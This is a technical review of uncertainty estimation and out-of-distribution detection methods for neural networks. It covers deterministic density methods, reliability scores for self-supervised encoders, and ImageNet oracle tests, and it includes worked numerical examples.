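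NUQ's advantage appears mainly when data are scarce. On the two-moons dataset with 2,000 labelled points, NUQ and DDU gave similar results. With 200 points, DDU's scores became rough and missed the uncertain region between the classes, while NUQ still identified it. In a larger test with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and street numbers as the unfamiliar data, Kotelevskii and colleagues report in their supplement nearly equal AUROCs of 0.897 for NUQ and 0.896 for DDU. DUQ reached 0.887, but only after careful tuning and replacing its gradient penalty with spectral normalisation, and its results varied much more between runs.

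### Attempts to relax the constraint

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, drop the constraint and train the encoder together with a set of prototypes, which are learned reference vectors in representation space. The network describes each input by its cosine similarity to every prototype, and extra loss terms keep these descriptions informative. The method works with any architecture because it does not depend on residual connections.

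They also argue that the constraint can cause feature collapse, the problem it is meant to solve. For Gaussian inputs, a function that can't stretch distances much has outputs concentrated around their average, which they regard as collapse. The theorem they cite is sound, but it concerns absolute distances. Dividing every feature by 10 makes all outputs ten times more concentrated but doesn't change their relative positions, so any ranking by Gaussian density stays the same. A better reason to drop the constraint is that spectral normalisation directly controls only the upper bound.

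Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network unchanged and look for an earlier layer where the classes have not yet collapsed. For each layer, they compute the variance within classes divided by the total variance. This ratio approaches zero as each class shrinks to a point; in the two-class plane it is 2/6, or 0.33. They also compute the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class mean. They choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those whose variance ratio exceeds 0.2, compress its output, and fit a Gaussian to each class.

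In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer, but the ordinary network also had intermediate layers that were uncollapsed and accurate. On Dirty-MNIST, computing VGG-16's density from an earlier layer raised its AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0 (rounded), without residual connections or retraining. VGG-16 thus lost the information that separated clothing from digits only in its later layers. However, choosing the layer and fitting the Gaussians both require class labels.

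Other recent methods keep spectral normalisation. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, apply it to the encoder, rescale the log density to a number s between 0 and 1, and multiply the logits by s. This amounts to temperature scaling with T = 1/s for each input. Far from the training data, s falls to 0, so the predictions become uniform. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) applies spectral normalisation only to the head of a vision transformer. This limits how fast the logits can change but can't restore differences between inputs that the encoder has removed.

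### Adding uncertainty to a frozen network

DDU's constraint has to be in place during training, so it is no use to someone who has downloaded a finished network. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, add uncertainty without changing any weights. Their method, GAPA (Gaussian process activations), works on the activation functions, such as ReLU or tanh, inside the network:

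1. Run training inputs through the frozen network and store the values that enter the activation functions of a chosen layer. This step needs no labels.
2. Compress the stored vectors into a smaller set of representative points by clustering.
3. Replace each activation function with a Gaussian process whose mean equals the original function and whose variance depends on the distance to the stored points. For a new input, use only the nearest 50 or so.
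4. Pass the variance through the remaining layers to obtain a variance for each logit.

Suppose a Gaussian process has one stored point, a length scale of 1 and a maximum variance of 1. At distance d from the point, the variance is 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. A linear layer then multiplies each variance by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 and −1, variances of 0.2 and 0.1 give 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.9.

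The means stay the same, so the average logits and the predicted class do too. The class probabilities can still change because the final step uses the variance of the logits.

GAPA had an AUROC of 0.931 on a ResNet-44 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and street numbers as the unfamiliar data, compared with 0.885 for the unmodified network and 0.901 for SNGP. VaLLA, a method that approximates a distribution over the weights, was almost as good at 0.928, but its test took 273 seconds compared with 2.9 for GAPA. On a ResNet-56, VaLLA was slightly better, at 0.960 compared with 0.953 for GAPA.

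Bergna and colleagues also compared GAPA with DDU on a small network trained on MNIST, with Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data. GAPA had an AUROC of 0.963 and DDU 0.921. This is weak evidence of how DDU performs as designed, because the network had two layers without residual connections and the researchers fitted the density after ordinary training.

Bergna and colleagues stored activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, on Wikipedia articles and used GAPA to separate other Wikipedia text from general web pages. With about 1,000 or more representative points, GAPA did better than any single temperature applied to the logits. They point out that the model had probably seen plenty of web text in training, but the score reflects distance from the stored examples, so the choice of examples determines what counts as unfamiliar. The method's main limitation is the memory needed to store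 them.

Researchers now treat the two-sided constraint as helpful rather than necessary. The *probly* package of Hofman and colleagues still implements DDU with spectral normalisation and residual connections, as the original paper prescribes. But Kotelevskii and colleagues, who used spectral normalisation in training, found that NUQ works well enough without it, and GAPA does not use it. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg repeat the warning of Postels and colleagues that these single-pass estimates are sensitive to architecture and training. They add that such methods lack the diversity of solutions in an ensemble.

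## Encoders trained without labels

Most of the scores described so far depend on labels, if only because the encoder was trained on them. Many encoders now come from self-supervised training, which uses no labels, and are released without a prediction head, so there are no logits to score. The tasks they will be used for may not exist yet, so there are no predictions to check either. An uncertainty score then has to measure the uncertainty of the representation vector itself.

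### Self-supervised training

Self-supervised training replaces labels with a task built from the data. SimCLR, a common method for images, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give the two copies vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and copies of different pictures vectors that point in different directions. MoCo uses the same principle, called contrastive learning. BYOL and SimSiam use only the matching pairs. An encoder could satisfy that task by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent this, both methods hold one side of each pair fixed while they update the other. After training, a user typically freezes the encoder and fits a small head to labelled examples of a later task, such as identifying birds. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) lists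 performance guarantees for such later models as an open question.

### Representation reliability

Park and colleagues define the reliability of an input's representation as average performance on later tasks:

Reli(x) = (1/|T|) Σ_t Perf_t(x)

T is the set of later tasks, and Perf_t measures how well heads for task t do on input x. The definition assumes the best possible head for each task, so a low value indicates a fault in the representation rather than in the head's training. With several encoders, each gets its own head, and Perf_t evaluates the average of the heads' predictions.

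They measure performance on classification tasks with either the Brier score or the entropy of the prediction, both negated so that higher is better. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Suppose two heads give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. The Brier measure is −(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.08 if A is correct and −1.28 if B is correct. The entropy measure is −0.50 in both cases, because it depends only on how confident the later predictions are.

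Computing reliability requires the later tasks and, for the heads and the Brier score, their labels. Reliability is therefore the target that a label-free score is meant to predict. It differs from familiarity because an encoder may represent a new kind of object well enough for every later task.

### Why ensemble variance does not carry over

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble of classifiers trained with labels is a sign of uncertainty. Extending this method to encoders, by measuring how much their vectors for the same input vary, can fail completely. Park and colleagues prove that these vectors can differ without limit even when every prediction made from them agrees.

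The two-class plane illustrates the proof. Suppose one encoder places the centre of class A at (2,0), and a second rotates the whole plane by half a turn, placing the same input at (−2,0). The average of the two vectors is (0,0), and their variance, the mean squared distance from that average, is 4. If the first encoder has a head with log-odds of 4x₁ and the second has one with −4x₁, both give A a probability of 0.9997, and their predictions match on every other input too. If both encoders also multiply their vectors by 100, the variance rises to 40,000, but heads with log-odds of 0.04x₁ and −0.04x₁ still make the same predictions.

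The theorem assumes that a head can compensate for any linear change of coordinates, as an ordinary linear head can. The disagreement can be arbitrarily large only if the vectors can have any length. For vectors of length 1, the variance can't exceed 1, but it can get arbitrarily close to 1 while the later predictions still agree.

The same issue arises when one encoder embeds repeated images of the same object. *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (2026) compares frozen encoders on repeated sonar images of the same patches of seabed. A linear classifier for coral did well on the vectors, and the single direction it used was several times more reliable across repeat images than the vector as a whole. Much of the variation in the vectors therefore lay in directions the classifier did not use.

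### Neighbourhood consistency

Vectors from two encoders have no common coordinates, but the encoders can process the same reference inputs. Neighbourhood consistency, which Park and colleagues propose as a remedy, compares which of these inputs lie nearest to the new one:

1. Draw a reference set from the training data. It needs no labels.
2. Run the reference set and the new input through each encoder.
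3. For each encoder, list the k reference inputs nearest to the new input.
4. For each pair of encoders, divide the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one of them.
5. Average the result over all pairs. A high value indicates a reliable representation.

Suppose k is 4 and three encoders give the neighbour sets {a,b,c,d}, {a,b,c,e} and {a,b,f,g}. The first two sets share three inputs out of five, for an overlap of 3/5 = 0.60. The third set shares two out of six with each of the others, for overlaps of 2/6 = 0.33. The average is 0.42. (The published formula divides by the square of the number of encoders instead of the number of pairs, which gives 0.14 here but ranks inputs in the same order.)

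Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the two encoders in the plane have identical neighbour sets and a consistency of 1. Stretching the plane along one axis can change the sets and lower consistency, even though a linear head could undo the stretch, so low consistency does not always mean that a representation is unreliable.

The score can also detect problems that neighbour distance misses. Park and colleagues give the example of a fox that lies close to a dog and far from a cat in one encoder, but close to the cat and far from the dog in another. The distance to the nearest neighbour is small in both, so the fox appears reliable. The variance of its vectors may also be small if the dog and the cat have swapped places around it. Only comparing the fox's neighbours across the two encoders reveals the difference between them.

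*To Align or Not To Align* (2026), a study of agreement between pairs of encoders, supports using local neighbourhoods. It measures almost the same overlap, the share of k neighbours that two encoders have in common. Across the models tested, average overlap correlated more strongly with performance on later tasks than a measure of global agreement did.

### What a shared neighbour guarantees

The theoretical case for the score is a bound on the variance of later predictions. Suppose some reference input r lies within a distance ε of the new input x in every encoder. Suppose also that no head's output changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. Park and colleagues prove that, for any later task:

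variance of predictions for x ≤ (√2 · L · ε + σ_r)²

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the predictions for r across the encoders. The proof uses the fact that each encoder's prediction for x is within Lε of its own prediction for r. If σ_r is small, the predictions for r differ little between encoders, so the predictions for x can't differ much either.

With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ_r = 0.05, the standard deviation of the predictions for x is at most 0.19. With ε = 0.5, the bound rises to 0.76, which is useless if the predictions are probabilities, because their standard deviation can never exceed 0.5.

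The score only approximates the conditions of the theorem. It counts shared neighbours without checking that they are close, so an input far from all the training data can score well if every encoder lists the same distant neighbours. It also doesn't check that the neighbours are reliable, which would require the later tasks. The hope is that having more shared neighbours makes it more likely that at least one is reliable. A larger k offers more candidates but includes more distant ones. In the experiments, a k of about 100 worked best with 5,000 reference images.

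Predictions can be wrong even when the variance is small. If every encoder places a fox among the same dogs, the heads trained later may all classify it as a dog.

A partial converse holds when later predictions for the reference inputs agree closely and none of those inputs stays near x in every encoder. In that case, either x is far from the reference set in all the encoders or the later predictions for x disagree. The proof requires outputs to differ at least in proportion to the distance between their representations. Park and colleagues cite linear heads as an example, but a linear head with fewer outputs than features lacks this property. For example, a head that multiplies the first of two features by 4 and ignores the second gives (2,8) and (2,0) the same output. Ordinary classification heads have far fewer outputs than features, so the converse does not cover them.

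### A single encoder with noisy weights

Few users have several encoders trained in the same way. For users with only one, Park and colleagues copy the encoder, add independent Gaussian noise to all the weights of each copy, and compute neighbourhood consistency across the original and the copies. They reason that a representation is more likely to be sound if its neighbours stay the same under small changes to the weights. The bound above also applies here, but r only has to stay close to x on average over the noise, not in every copy. This method requires access to the weights, whereas measuring consistency between separately trained encoders requires only their outputs.

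If the noise is too small, the copies are almost identical and every input scores close to 1, while too much noise makes the neighbours random and every score close to 0. At levels in between, robust inputs keep their neighbours and fragile ones lose them. The procedure therefore tries 21 noise levels, from 0.00001 to 1, on the training inputs and keeps the level at which their scores vary most. This choice requires no labels and came close to the best achievable one, which the researchers found by checking each level against later performance.

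For SimCLR encoders, restricting the noise to directions that change the training loss raised the correlation with later performance, but doing so requires the loss function and training examples.

### Rank correlations with later performance

To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained ten encoders with different random seeds for each combination of method, network and dataset. They froze the encoders and fitted linear heads, each to distinguish two classes. With ten classes there are 45 such tasks, and each test image is used in nine. They then compared each score with measured reliability using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

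The correlations below use the entropy measure of reliability. Vectors are scaled to length 1, except when the score is the vector's length. In the last two rows, the encoders were trained on Tiny ImageNet and the later tasks came from a different dataset. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Encoders and later tasks | Neighbourhood consistency | Distance to nearest neighbour | Vector length | Ensemble variance |
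|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.32 | −0.31 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| MoCo, ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet to STL-10 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.17 |

Ensemble variance was almost useless or misleading, as the negative theorem suggests it can be. How well neighbour distance worked depended heavily on the training method. For BYOL on CIFAR-100, the images nearest to the training data tended to have the least confident later predictions. Sun and colleagues attributed the failure of unnormalised distances to differences in vector length, but such differences can't explain the BYOL result (−0.31), which comes from vectors of equal length.

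Neighbourhood consistency correlated positively with reliability in all 30 settings, but the correlations were modest. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.39 means that the score orders about 70% of image pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations were lower when the measure of reliability took into account whether predictions were correct. With the Brier measure, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.33 for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and from 0.32 to 0.17 for BYOL on CIFAR-100.

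Vector length beat consistency in 6 of the 18 transfer settings on the entropy measure. Its correlation on that measure was also positive in all 30 settings, and it needs neither a reference set nor a second encoder. However, its stability advantage disappears with a single encoder. For one ResNet-50 trained with BYOL on CIFAR-10, length had an average correlation of −0.09, while consistency under weight noise reached 0.35.

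The noisy-weight version also had positive correlations throughout. In the settings of the first two rows, its correlations were 0.33 for SimCLR and 0.31 for BYOL, compared with 0.24 and −0.23 for neighbour distance from a single encoder. With MoCo and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, neighbour distance and length both did slightly better (0.35) than the noisy-weight version (0.32).

These scores rate individual inputs. Other label-free metrics rate a whole encoder, usually from the geometry of its vectors. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared such metrics on 260 vision models and six datasets. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the vectors occupy locally, was the most reliable predictor of later accuracy, but its reliability varied with the architecture and the training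 objective, much as the reliability of neighbour distance does for single inputs.

### Why vector length carries information

SimCLR and similar methods compare only the directions of vectors, but the lengths aren't arbitrary. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the vector it changes, so every update makes the vector longer. For example, moving a vector of length 2 by 0.5 at a right angle gives a length of √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06. Inputs that resemble many training examples benefit from more updates, so their vectors should end up longer.

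The experiments fit this account. In a simulation where some classes were more common than others, the common classes developed longer vectors. SimCLR and SimSiam encoders trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly shorter vectors for new CIFAR-10 images than for their training images, and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images. Encoders trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern with the datasets swapped.

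An embedding's length reflects how common the input's features were in training, which may be why it does well in transfer tests, where many inputs are unfamiliar. Length has no proven link to accuracy, and Draganov and colleagues leave open whether a bound can be derived that connects it to correct classification or to distance from the training data. Consistency computed on normalised vectors ignores length, so the two scores use different information.

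### Encoders that output their own uncertainty

An encoder can also learn to produce an uncertainty estimate along with its vector. Nakamura, Okada and Taniguchi (2022), in *Representation Uncertainty in Self-Supervised Learning as Variational Inference*, added such an output to SimSiam and called the result VI-SimSiam. Ordinary SimSiam predicts the vector of one altered copy from the other. VI-SimSiam predicts a distribution over directions, with a centre μ and a concentration κ. A high κ means that the distribution is narrow and the encoder is confident. Training maximises:

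log C(κ) + κ · log(1 + cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between μ and the other copy's actual vector, and C(κ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A high κ fits well only if the two copies match closely. In three dimensions, the best κ is 18.5 when cos θ is 0.9 and 2.5 when it is 0.5. Real representations have many more dimensions, but pictures whose altered copies are hard to match still receive a low κ.

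The encoder and κ are both learned without labels. To test κ, Nakamura and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes, fitted classifiers to the frozen vectors, and checked whether κ was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.72 with a linear classifier and 0.76 with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Pictures with the lowest κ had few noticeable features. Random cropping lowered the average κ from 853 to 812, a small change compared with its standard deviation of about 144 across uncropped pictures.

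The extra output affects the representation. Linear classification accuracy was 64% for VI-SimSiam and 41% for SimSiam after 50 rounds of training, but 77% and 82% after 500. The researchers suspect that VI-SimSiam lowers κ for difficult pictures instead of learning to match them. DINO, a forerunner of the DINOv2 encoder in the next two sections, avoids this trade-off because its training already produces a probability distribution for each picture. The entropy of that distribution detected errors with an AUROC of 0.67.

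Other encoders learn by predicting the representation of a hidden part of the input from the visible part. The usual predictor makes one guess, even when several are plausible. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) lets the predictor sample from a learned distribution of possible completions. This yields an uncertainty value for each hidden region, which tends to be higher where the prediction error is larger. Because these values measure uncertainty about hidden regions, they may not indicate whether the representation of a fully visible image is reliable.

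*Var-JEPA* (2026) takes a similar approach but also tests it on downstream tasks. On several real-world tabular datasets, discarding the most uncertain test examples raised the accuracy of downstream classifiers on the rest.

### Uncertainty on new datasets

*URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that tests whether uncertainty estimates remain useful on datasets with new classes. The benchmark finds each test image's nearest neighbor in the same dataset and counts the representation as correct if the two images share a class. Its measure, R-AUROC, is the probability that a random incorrect representation has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. The benchmark uses labels only for evaluation and doesn't require a head to be added later.

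One study compared eleven methods trained on ImageNet and tested on images of birds, cars and products from online shops. The best average scores were 0.569 for MCInfoNCE, a contrastive method that, like VI-SimSiam, learns a concentration for each image, and 0.568 for loss prediction, which uses labels. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples of the new classes reached 0.68 with softmax entropy.

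MCInfoNCE's training objective uses no labels, but its result isn't evidence for a wholly label-free procedure. Every method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers chose each method's settings using labelled validation images from the new datasets. This choice matters because R-AUROC on ImageNet hardly predicted R-AUROC on the new data, with a rank correlation of 0.09. A measure that needs no labels, the share of ImageNet images that received a higher uncertainty after cropping, predicted it better, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

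The benchmark tests how well an uncertainty score ranks images against one another when all of them come from new datasets. This is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Kirchhof and colleagues found that methods that were good at one were not necessarily good at the other.

### Pretrained uncertainty heads

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) uses loss prediction to add a ready-made uncertainty output to an existing encoder. The encoder and its classifier, both trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, stay frozen while a small extra head is trained on the encoder's vectors. For each pair of training images, the head is trained to give the image with the higher classification loss an uncertainty at least 0.1 higher. Computing that loss requires class labels, but the finished head needs none on new data.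 Because the encoder stays frozen, its vectors can be stored once and reused, which cut training time for a large network from 18 days to about two and a half hours.

*GeoFlowVLM* (2026) replaces class labels with captions. It trains its uncertainty scores on the frozen vectors of a million captioned images, so it still depends on human descriptions of those images.

The pretrained head had an R-AUROC of 0.79 on ImageNet-21k, 0.74 on photographs of pets and 0.50 on street numbers, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's own softmax entropy had similar scores of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.52. The head therefore seems to have learned roughly what the classifier's output already contained, but it is a much smaller module and doesn't require the classifier.

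Like softmax entropy, the head's uncertainty score mainly detects ambiguity. It was higher for ImageNet images that annotators had given several labels or none, with an AUROC of 0.70, and it rose as the researchers blurred images or covered parts of them. It separated the pretraining images from those of new datasets barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503. Kirchhof and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the head is meant for new datasets, where a score that responded to unfamiliarity would be high for every image.

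They also used the head to improve image search on the pet photographs. The nearest match belonged to the wrong breed for 22.8% of queries. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries reduced this to 19.6%, and also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the searched collection reduced it to 16.3%. They selected the 10% separately within each class, which requires class labels, although they describe the procedure as fully unsupervised. A user without labels would have to apply one threshold to all the images.

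## Recognising unfamiliar images on ImageNet

Better encoders improve most of the scores described so far, but Li and colleagues argue that better encoders won't solve the underlying problem. Doubt about which known class to assign and distance from the training examples are both different from the probability that an input came from a different distribution. The ICML conference published an earlier version, *Position* (2025), as a position paper, which argues that a field should change course. The extended version tests the argument mainly on ImageNet classifiers.

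### The oracle test

A distance score can fail because the representation doesn't contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, or because the distance gives that difference too little weight. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle:

1. Run ImageNet pictures and pictures from one unfamiliar collection through a frozen classifier, and keep the representations from just before the head.
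2. Train a linear classifier on some of these representations to separate familiar from unfamiliar.
3. Measure its AUROC on the rest.

The oracle has a large advantage over a real detector, which has no examples from the unfamiliar collection. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible and attribute it to indistinguishable representations.

The experiments tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs) on three image collections: textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD consists of photographs from ImageNet-21k whose classes don't overlap with the usual 1,000. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

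In their small-scale illustration, the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its own test images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. However, the evidence for overlap is a plot of the two main directions in a 512-dimensional feature space, so a linear oracle might still find a difference in other directions.

### Irrelevant directions

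To estimate how much error irrelevant directions cause, Li and colleagues computed the principal components (main directions of variation) of the familiar and unfamiliar representations together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC, and used the improvement from discarding the rest as their estimate.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the selected directions raise it to 0.86, and the oracle reaches 0.92. The total error of 0.25 then splits into 0.08 from indistinguishable representations, 0.11 from irrelevant directions and 0.06 from other causes.

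This selection produced the average gain of more than 10 points mentioned in the first section. It closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle for the ViTs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is also meant to discount uninformative directions but uses only familiar data, barely helped the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD and sometimes made them worse.

A calculation shows why using extra directions makes unfamiliar images much harder to detect. If the familiar representations form a unit Gaussian and the unfamiliar ones form another whose centre is 4 units away along one direction, a score that uses only that direction has an AUROC above 0.99. Squared distance over 32 directions has an AUROC of about 0.88, and over 768 directions, the number in ViT-B/16, about 0.61. The shift adds 16 to the average squared distance in every case, but the other directions add random variation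 that obscures this difference.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) proves a general version of this argument for a single Gaussian. If the unfamiliar data have the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal variation, not on the shift's direction. A detector can't pick out the useful direction without unfamiliar examples.

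The useful directions also do not carry over to other datasets. For ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on textures and iNaturalist, so the 10-point gain helps diagnose what goes wrong but does not provide a deployable method.

### Does a linear oracle bound every detector?

Li and colleagues conclude that no representation-based method can remove the oracle's remaining error. This does not follow in general, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only use differences along one direction. Suppose half the unfamiliar inputs in the two-class plane form a unit Gaussian around (0,8) and the other half form one around (0,−8). Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are then both spread symmetrically around the origin, so every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but distance to the nearest class centre has an AUROC of almost 1.

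The oracle is still a useful benchmark. Linear separation is easier with hundreds of features than with two, and the best of six published scores stayed below the oracle for every model in the study's scaling experiment. But a linear classifier only approximates the likelihood ratio, which sets the true limit for a given representation. This ratio is the density of unfamiliar inputs at a given point in the representation space divided by the density of familiar inputs there.

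That limit is also specific to one layer of one network. Jimenez and Katzfuss found with VGG-16 that earlier layers can keep differences that later ones lose. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that using intermediate layers improved softmax confidence on CLIP models by 10.2% on average and MaxLogit by 4.3%. Retraining can change the limit too. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) used a second network as a teacher when training a ResNet-50 on images from a single domain. Mahalanobis distance then accepted 14% of images from other domains at the FPR95 threshold, down from 26%. The paper still describes detecting new classes within the same domain as largely unsolved.

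Errors in the benchmarks affect the oracle as well. Some collections of supposedly unfamiliar images contain pictures of ImageNet objects, which a good detector should accept. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 full collections with smaller samples that had been cleaned of such pictures for the NINCO benchmark. For EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full collections and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On textures, a collection used in the oracle test, it was 21.2% on the full collection and 9.7% on the cleaned sample. Some of the "irreducible" error in the oracle test may therefore be mislabelling.

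The oracle can also overstate how well the representation distinguishes new classes, because it may learn to recognise the source of a picture. Photographs gathered separately from ImageNet can differ in framing, lighting or image processing.

Balachandran found a more serious benchmark fault while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, although a linear oracle separated familiar from unfamiliar documents perfectly. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data, and memos were still in the detector's reference set. After Balachandran retrained the network without them, AUROC rose to 0.911. So a wide gap between oracle and detector can come from a faulty test. A check of 24 common pairs of image collections found the same symptoms in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for legitimate reasons. The check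 did not cover ImageNet classifiers.

In 19 correctly constructed settings, Balachandran's oracle had AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors usually had lower ones. The gap ranged from almost zero for house numbers against CIFAR-10 to 0.29 for a difficult category of newsgroup posts. These gaps are only a rough guide because the oracle and the Mahalanobis detector used different representations. In one setting, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the oracle (0.940 versus 0.918).

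### Doubt about the label is not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues also measured label-space scores for 14 ImageNet models on the same three collections. MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and MaxLogit, entropy and energy all averaged above 60%.

Label-space scores mistake some unfamiliar images for familiar ones partly because some ImageNet pictures have several valid labels. The scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images must accept many of these pictures, so it also accepts unfamiliar images with similar confidence.

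The opposite failure is high confidence on an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, to separate cars from trucks, then showed it images of dogs. The network classified many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. With only two classes, one truck-like feature is enough to make a network confident.

The results for text are similar but harder to interpret. BART, a language model, was trained on the Multi-NLI collection to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, label-space scores had an FPR95 of 95% or more, no better than an uninformative score. SNLI's pairs come from a new source, but they have the same three labels as Multi-NLI's, so confidence on them would be a fault only if BART's answers were wrong.

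### Hybrid scores

Since the two kinds of score measure different things, combining them might help. Li and colleagues tried two hybrids. One adds normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The other, ViM, combines energy with the length of a part of the representation that has little effect on the logits. Both improved detection of textures for many models, but neither was consistently better than Mahalanobis distance or MSP alone on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. A hybrid also can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images when feature collapse has given them the same representation, because the logits are computed from that representation.

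Yang and colleagues, who object to combining two scores from the same full representation, designed CORE to split the representation in two first. If w is the head's weight vector for the predicted class, then:

φ(x) = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ(x)·w / ‖w‖²) w

The part φ∥ lies along w and determines the logit of the predicted class. The residual φ⊥ is perpendicular to w and has no effect on that logit. CORE works as follows:

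1. For each class, average the residuals of its training images and keep the direction of the average.
2. For a new image, compute the cosine of the angle between its residual and the stored direction for the predicted class.
3. Compute the energy score with its sign reversed, so that high values indicate familiarity.
4. Rescale both scores using their mean and standard deviation on familiar images, and add them.

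Suppose there are three features, the head uses only the first, and class A has an average representation of (2, 3, 0). Its residual direction is then (0, 1, 0). Images at (2, 2.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5, 2.5) have the same logits. The cosines between their residuals and class A's residual direction are 0.98 and 0.20, so the second image looks less familiar.

Across five combinations of network and training data, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.836 for Mahalanobis++, 0.813 for the cosine alone and 0.806 for energy alone. Energy and the cosine therefore complement each other. The word "orthogonal" might suggest that they are also independent, but they are not, because energy uses the logits of all classes and the residual affects those of the classes not predicted. In the two cases Yang and colleagues examined, the correlations between the components were 0.30 and 0.40.

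CORE's lead over Mahalanobis++ is partly due to the small reference set in these tests, which suits CORE because it estimates only one direction per class. With the full training set, CORE still led on the three ImageNet networks, but on ViT-B/16 the margin was 0.851 to 0.848. CORE is a better hybrid than the ones Li and colleagues tested, though it still needs a residual that differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE weakens when the unfamiliar classes are very similar to the known ones.

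### Outlier exposure and an extra class

Outlier exposure shows the network unfamiliar examples during training. It adds a term to the usual loss that rewards equal probabilities for all K classes on a collection of outliers:

loss = average of −log p_y over familiar images + α · average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k over outliers

The outliers used in training represent the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive later. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting outliers in text, explains that training data fully representative of future outliers are hard to find, so the method relies on a large and varied substitute.

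Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that were corrupted or came from other collections. For many applications the better detection does not justify this loss, because a classifier should still recognise a blurred cat, not just become unsure about it.

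*AOE* (2026) traces a side effect of this kind to the uniform target. For an outlier, one training step of size η changes the gap between two logits from z_i − z_j to:

(z_i − z_j) − η(p_i − p_j)

The more probable class's logit falls relative to the others, so differences between the logits shrink. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and η = 1, the gap between the first two falls from 1 to 0.58. This is intended for outliers, but it can also affect familiar images because they pass through the same weights. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a bird classifier, where a term that pushed outlier logits towards zero improved detection but reduced classification accuracy.

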